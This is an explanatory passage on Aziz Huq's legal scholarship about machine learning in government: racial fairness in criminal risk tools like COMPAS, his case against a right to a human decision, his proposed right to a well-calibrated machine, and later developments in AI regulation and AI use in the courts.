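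The other question is whether the government has classified people by race. If it has, judges apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason for the rule and a close fit between the two. The Supreme Court has defended this partly by arguing that official racial categories encourage prejudice among the public. Huq replies that a variable inside software is unlikely to have that effect, because the public never sees it. COMPAS does not use race, and removing it from software that does may change little, because other facts about a person, such as prior arrests, correlate with race.

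He adds that a ban on using race can make predictions worse and so lead to the loss of lives or property. That depends on the tool. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues added race to their model of Broward County, its accuracy did not improve. His main criticism still holds, because a tool that leaves out race and has well-meaning designers can still lead to far more Black people being jailed.

### The net burden on a racial minority

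Huq did not think computer scientists had the answer either, because they had produced many definitions of fairness but no agreed way to choose among them. He therefore asked why racial inequality in criminal justice matters, and answered that it deepens racial stratification, the lasting division of society into higher and lower racial groups. By a 2001 estimate, about a third of Black men could expect to go to prison at some point. Their children grow up without them, and neighbours who have never committed a crime also suffer some of the harm.

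He proposes to judge a tool by the net burden it places on a racial minority. He would count what the group gains when the tool prevents crime and subtract what it loses through detention and arrest, including harm to families and neighbours. For serious crimes, he argues, most of the harms and benefits fall on the offender and the victim, so a single cutoff for everyone is efficient and fair. For minor crimes the wider harms are relatively large and, according to the studies he cites, fall on minority communities and not on the majority. For these crimes he favours different cutoffs for different racial groups.

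The 2017 paper assumed that the cost of detention, *c*, is the same whoever is detained. Huq in effect lets it vary by race. Suppose *c* is 0.2 for a white defendant but 0.3 for a Black defendant, because of the added harm to families and neighbours. A court would then detain a white defendant with a 25% risk and release a Black defendant with the same risk. The cutoffs differ because the costs differ, not because anyone has tried to equalise error rates. Huq considers those rates, which ProPublica and Northpointe had argued over, much less important than the burden of detention.

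This is a better test than equal error rates, because it counts the victims of crime as well as the people in jail, and many victims of crime in Black neighbourhoods are Black. It is also much harder to apply. Huq concedes that governments have collected very little data on the wider harm done by arrests and detention. Without that data, officials could defend almost any cutoff by choosing convenient estimates.

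Huq acknowledged that the proposal also faces a legal obstacle. Separate cutoffs are racial classifications, and he expected them to raise the same constitutional objections as affirmative action. He responded that a doctrine requiring an inefficient and racially unjust result is itself indefensible. The Supreme Court has since moved further from his position, ruling in 2023 against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

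Race is also a crude measure of the harm Huq has in mind. Detaining a white single mother may do more harm to other people than detaining a Black man without children. A tool could consider dependants, or how many people from a neighbourhood are already in prison, without using race. That would capture much of the harm and be more likely to survive a court challenge, though it would miss the stigma that mass imprisonment attaches to a whole racial group.

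Some legal scholars would instead change what happens to people with high scores. They argue that if racial bias has distorted the data, the scores cannot justify locking anyone up, and that if the scores are accurate, the state should respond to high risk with support wherever it can, such as treatment or help with housing. Corbett-Davies and colleagues had mentioned this possibility in passing. This approach avoids the argument over racial cutoffs, because a high score is much less of a burden when it leads to help. But it gives a judge little guidance about a defendant who is likely to attack someone that night. The court still needs a cutoff for such cases, and Huq's question about where to put it remains.

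### Lawsuits and the design of systems

In the *Cornell Law Review* article *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State* (2020), Huq moved beyond criminal justice and race. He considered how governments use machine learning to decide whom to investigate and who gets welfare benefits, and how this affects due process and privacy as well as equality. He thought that judges could adapt the existing rules on due process and equality, but that privacy law needed bigger changes. He was also concerned about enforcement, because Americans mostly enforce their constitutional rights through individual lawsuits, while the harm from machine learning comes from decisions about a system's design that affect everyone it scores.

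Suppose, using the invented figures above, that one of the 320 people in Group A with a mistaken high score sues. He cannot prove the mistake, because his file looks like those of the 480 people who will reoffend. Someone can find the gap between 64% and 10% only by examining the scores and later conduct of both groups. Even if he wins, the court may release him and leave the tool unchanged.

A real case, *State v. Loomis* (2016), went much the same way. A Wisconsin defendant argued that due process entitled him to know how COMPAS had calculated his score. The state's supreme court ruled against him, reasoning that the data came from public records or his own answers, so he could have corrected any errors. Huq pointed out in the Duke article that this missed the point of the complaint, which was mainly about how the tool weighed the data. The judges also noted concerns about race but did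 not connect them to any legal claim.

In the Cornell article, Huq proposes combining regulation before the state adopts a tool with lawsuits on behalf of large groups afterwards, and he considers each necessary to the other. A year later, in *The Collapse of Constitutional Remedies*, he argued that individual lawsuits often fail even when the injury is as obvious as a dog bite. A person injured by an algorithm may not know about the injury.

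The book also reveals a weakness in the article's solution. Group lawsuits go before the same courts that turned Adolph Lyons away in the chokehold case. If judges are as reluctant to change how agencies use algorithms, the solution will depend mostly on regulation, which requires governments to restrict tools that their own agencies want to use. Huq examined one possible rule in *A Right to a Human Decision*, also from 2020.

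That year he also began to write about the companies that collect the data. He and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, published *Economies of Surveillance* in the *Harvard Law Review*. The essay discusses *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, in which Shoshana Zuboff argues that technology companies profit by using personal data to predict and influence what people do. It began Huq's work with Cuéllar on data and corporate power.

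## What does Huq think the law should do about AI in government?

Huq wants the law to require better machines. He thinks guaranteeing everyone a human decision-maker would often make government decisions worse. He looked for a general justification for such a guarantee in *A Right to a Human Decision* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2020) and did not find one.

### Where the right comes from

The clearest form of the right is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation took effect in May 2018, but the idea goes back to a French law of 1978, and Huq found that the earlier versions had almost no practical effect. Article 22 has large gaps. It doesn't cover criminal or security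 investigations, and it doesn't apply if the person consents, if a contract makes the automated decision necessary, or if another law authorises it. It also stops applying once a human meaningfully reviews the result, and the regulation doesn't explain what counts as meaningful.

Huq's main American example is *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 case in which a defendant tried and failed to learn how COMPAS had calculated his score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not as "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender could safely stay in the community, so a judge still has to make that decision. Huq also thinks the constitutional right to a jury would probably prevent a machine from deciding whether someone is guilty.

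Huq thinks machine learning suits only decisions that officials make in large numbers, that depend on a prediction, and for which there is plenty of past data. Bail and welfare eligibility can meet these conditions, but most trials can't, because they involve moral judgement. He also points out that no decision is purely a machine's, since people choose the training data, the type of model and the outcome to predict. A right to a human decision must therefore mean a right to have a person look at the case after the machine has classified it.

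### Why Huq rejects it

One argument for the right to a human decision is that people make fewer mistakes than machines. Huq replies that for predictions the evidence mostly points the other way. He cites a study of domestic violence cases in which researchers estimated that letting a machine choose whom to release would cut reoffending from 20% to 10%. He also describes how Flint, Michigan, where lead had contaminated the drinking water, had an effective machine-learning tool for identifying defective pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgement and found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

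Flint shows the harm that a preference for human judgement can do, but it is a poor test of a right to a human decision, because the tool sorted pipes rather than people and residents made the city abandon it without needing a legal right.

People may also want a human decision because they want to be heard and treated with dignity. Huq answers that it can be humiliating to stand in front of an official who judges you in a few minutes and may simply dislike you, whereas a machine doesn't judge anyone. He also doesn't accept that human decisions are easier to understand. Nobody can look inside a judge's head, and a defendant without legal training may find a courtroom as baffling as an algorithm. Some people hope that a human will show mercy, but Huq replies that, by definition, nobody has a right to mercy.

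The hardest case for him is that of Catherine Taylor, which he takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor, who lived in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person checked.

Huq replies that human reviewers also introduce mistakes. In 2005 the Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial gaps grew too. When probation officers overrode risk scores, their predictions became less accurate overall. Huq also expects many people with bad claims to appeal, and he thinks money and education will be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case.

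Suppose, for example, that a housing agency's tool rejects 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Eighty of those 100 appeal, and so do 300 people the tool rightly rejected. A reviewer who decides 80% of the appeals correctly will fix 64 mistakes and make 60 new ones, so the number of wrong decisions falls only from 100 to 96. If the reviewer is right 75% of the time, it rises to 115.

But even the less accurate reviewer gets 60 people the housing they qualify for. A simple count of mistakes gives equal weight to wrongly refusing someone a home and giving one to an applicant who doesn't qualify. Huq objects that an undeserving recipient takes a benefit that could have gone to someone in need. That is true of housing aid with a waiting list, but much less true of a benefit that everyone who qualifies can claim.

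Huq would rather spend the money on fixing the data, so that the tool does not wrongly flag others as it did Catherine Taylor. He adds that a mistaken result is not in itself a legal wrong, since criminal courts also accept some risk of convicting the innocent. Fixing the data may be the best policy for future applicants, but it does not help Taylor, who still needs somewhere to live.

Another argument is that the state owes people reasons when it acts against them. Huq answers that it often gives none, for instance when police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court refuses to hear an appeal. He adds that a tool's designers had reasons for their choices and built those reasons into the tool.

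Another is that the state should judge people as individuals and not by statistics about people like them. Huq thinks that predictions depend on generalisations whoever makes them, but he concedes that blame is different. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue. A friend standing in front of it can see that it is, and would notice if it weren't. Huq thinks punishment needs evidence like the friend's. If courts convicted people because of statistics about their neighbourhood, obeying the law would not protect anyone from conviction, so the threat of punishment would no longer deter crime. He considers this a narrow exception, because most government tools predict what people will do rather than establish what they have done.

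Finally, human involvement might limit harm to society as a whole. It could slow the use of armed drones, for example, or stop officials from trusting software too much. Huq is most sympathetic to the worry that machine learning gives more power to governments and companies that are already powerful. But he doubts that people exercising a right one at a time can change this. He points to half a century of procedural rights for criminal suspects, which the state has often got around by finding other ways to pressure suspects. He prefers regular audits and direct efforts to break up concentrated power.

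### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq suggests a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. He means more than statistical calibration, which a tool can have and still be unfair. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality. He left the details to his Cornell article on enforcement.

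Huq calls many of the tools now in government use highly flawed, so the industry's usual standards are a weak minimum. He is stricter about where machines should be used, and would not use them for moral judgements or to predict something that has no sound measure. He notes that critics have made this second objection to tools that assess criminal risk, because nobody has a good measure of a person's propensity to violence. If they are right, his test rules out some of the bail tools he uses to argue against human decisions.

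Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, agreed with Huq in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He predicted that people might eventually demand a right to a machine decision rather than a human one. He mentioned eBay's automated system for settling disputes between buyers and sellers, whose users are apparently more likely to come back than customers who never had a dispute. But an unhappy eBay customer can shop elsewhere, while someone claiming a state benefit has no other provider. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, also sided with Huq. She found it puzzling that lawmakers insist most on human involvement where the stakes are highest, despite strong evidence that automation works there.

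The best case for a human decision-maker rests on respect for citizens rather than on accuracy. The legal theorist T. R. S. Allan argues that the law has a moral claim on citizens' allegiance only if it treats them as responsible equals who can take part in decisions about themselves. On this view, even a machine that never made a mistake would wrong the people it sent to prison, because nobody would have listened to them. In a footnote, Huq admits that he may not have a complete response to Allan, and says only that he doesn't find the idea compelling. Allan's argument is much stronger for a prison sentence than for, say, choosing which tax returns to audit, so it might support a right to a human decision in a few grave matters, though not across government.

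Many people do think machines are less fair. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 people assessed sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation. Participants rated the algorithm alone as less fair than the human. Having a human review the recommendation closed the gap, even when the reviewer barely looked at it, although among Black liberals the gap only narrowed. The result shows that people care about having a human involved, but also that a government could win their trust by adding a token human review without fixing a bad tool.

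### What has changed since 2020

Governments have mostly endorsed the right to a human decision that Huq rejected, at least on paper. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among the right's supporters. Their proposals include letting people appeal to a human, letting them opt out of the machine's decision, and banning machines from making certain kinds of decision. Many of these endorsements appear in ethics guidelines, which are much weaker than laws. A 2022 White House blueprint, for example, said that people should be able to choose a human alternative only "where appropriate".

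Britain has loosened its version of Article 22, which it kept after leaving the European Union. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations fully automate important decisions in most cases, provided that people can contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Huq would presumably welcome the removal of an obstacle to automation, but not the reliance on individual appeals, which he considers a poor way to correct errors.

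Language models have also widened the range of decisions a machine could make. In 2020 Huq was writing mainly about tools that predict a single defined outcome, and he saw no prospect of machines making moral judgements in the foreseeable future. A language model can now produce an argued answer to a moral or legal question in seconds. Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen, whose work features in Stanford Law School's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, found that courts were already using AI for judicial as well as administrative tasks.

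Two of Huq's arguments work less well for general-purpose chatbots. He said that designers build their reasons into a tool when they choose its data and its target, but a chatbot's designers did not make those choices with bail hearings in mind. His proposed right is also harder to apply. An agency can compare a risk score with what people later did, but no later event shows whether an interpretation of a statute was correct.

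*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that people accept judges' opinions as legitimate because judges reason in a principled way from legal sources to a conclusion, whereas a language model only produces text that looks like such reasoning. Huq could answer that judges, too, sometimes reach a conclusion first and find the reasons afterwards. In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Cox 2026), Courtney Cox, a law professor at Fordham, discusses her argument that the debate over a right to a human decision has neglected moral uncertainty. Judges often struggle to explain a decision because they aren't sure what they ought to do, and having a human decide does not remove that doubt.

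### Policy before rights

In 2022 Huq broadened his criticism from one right to the use of rights as the main framework for regulating AI. *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay he and Cuéllar wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that governments should instead start from forward-looking policy. According to a summary of the essay, they expected disputes about AI to be about values as well as technology. For example, a rule about what a social media company's algorithm may recommend affects what people read and whom they meet, and so in time what they care about. A court deciding one person's claim is badly placed to settle such a question.

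In *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, Cuéllar and Huq (2022) considered it all but certain that regulators would also use AI themselves, because it was already so common in large organisations. They discussed the benefits and harms of using algorithms to define legal rules or help carry them out. If they are right, someone will need to check the regulators' own algorithms.

The weakness of a policy-first approach is that a majority may not care about the people a tool harms. Katyal (2026), in *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that private control, prediction and automation together put minorities at risk, and sets out how judges should adapt judicial review in response. Huq's work on remedies gives good reasons to doubt that judges will do this, but his work on democratic decline gives equally good reasons to doubt legislators, especially those whose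 gerrymandered districts leave them little to fear from voters.

Huq is also cautious about how far governments should go in policing online speech. In *Militant Democracy Comes to the Metaverse?*, he examines a theory from the 1930s, when fascists in Germany and Italy had used democratic freedoms to destroy democracy. Its supporters argued that a democracy may restrict the rights of people who want to overthrow it, for example by banning their parties. Huq told Gultasli in July 2026 that the approach had produced "more misfires than successes" in Europe. He wants governments to learn from both the failures and the successes and adapt what worked, but not to apply the whole theory to digital platforms. In the same interview he said that many platforms' algorithms steer users towards more radical material, but that few studies have linked this to changes in political behaviour, and that their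 findings are often inconclusive. This uncertainty is a further reason for caution, because restricting speech would certainly do harm.

### Who gains power from AI

Huq also told Gultasli that AI is shifting power from private actors to the state. He said the most significant public uses researchers have studied are in criminal law, social control and national security, where governments coerce people and often work in secret. That research is good evidence about those fields but weaker evidence about government as a whole, because researchers may study coercive tools more than harmless ones. Huq's 2020 article mentions a tool that the Environmental Protection Agency uses to assess toxic chemicals. Flint, for a time, used machine learning to help residents who had little power of their own.

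He also sees power shifting from the state to a few companies. The American government relies on Amazon for much of its computing and on Palantir, a data analysis company, for many of its predictions. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has spoken openly about how he thinks the state should govern. Huq offered these examples without figures. The dependence is partly mutual, since governments are valuable customers and write the laws that their suppliers must obey. Still, it exposes a gap in his earlier argument. In 2020 he played down the secrecy of companies that own algorithms, arguing that firms also use employment contracts to stop people from sharing what they know. But a right to a well-calibrated machine is of little use if the company that owns it won't let anyone test it.

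His most contestable claim is that projects using AI to help weaker parties in the legal system are very hard to find at scale. Many people seem to be using AI to help themselves. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share in which someone had no lawyer had long averaged 11% but reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The growth was concentrated in types of case that involve formulaic documents, which chatbots write easily. Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 randomly chosen court documents through AI-detection software, which flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from 2026, according to MIT Technology Review's *How courts are coping with a flood of AI generated lawsuits* (2026).

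These people are using ordinary chatbots rather than the special projects Huq had in mind, so he may be right about the projects and still underestimate how much access has changed. But people who file lawsuits don't necessarily win them, and the other side can use AI too. Markovic (2025), in *Equal Justice and Generative AI*, expects the technology to entrench inequality in civil courts unless the courts change. He wants trained workers to help people without lawyers use AI tools responsibly, and courts to require reasonable checks of the facts and legal authorities in their filings. Curl, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) also see bottlenecks that can keep AI from improving the results clients care about. The reforms they survey include new ways for judges to manage cases and wider use of arbitration.
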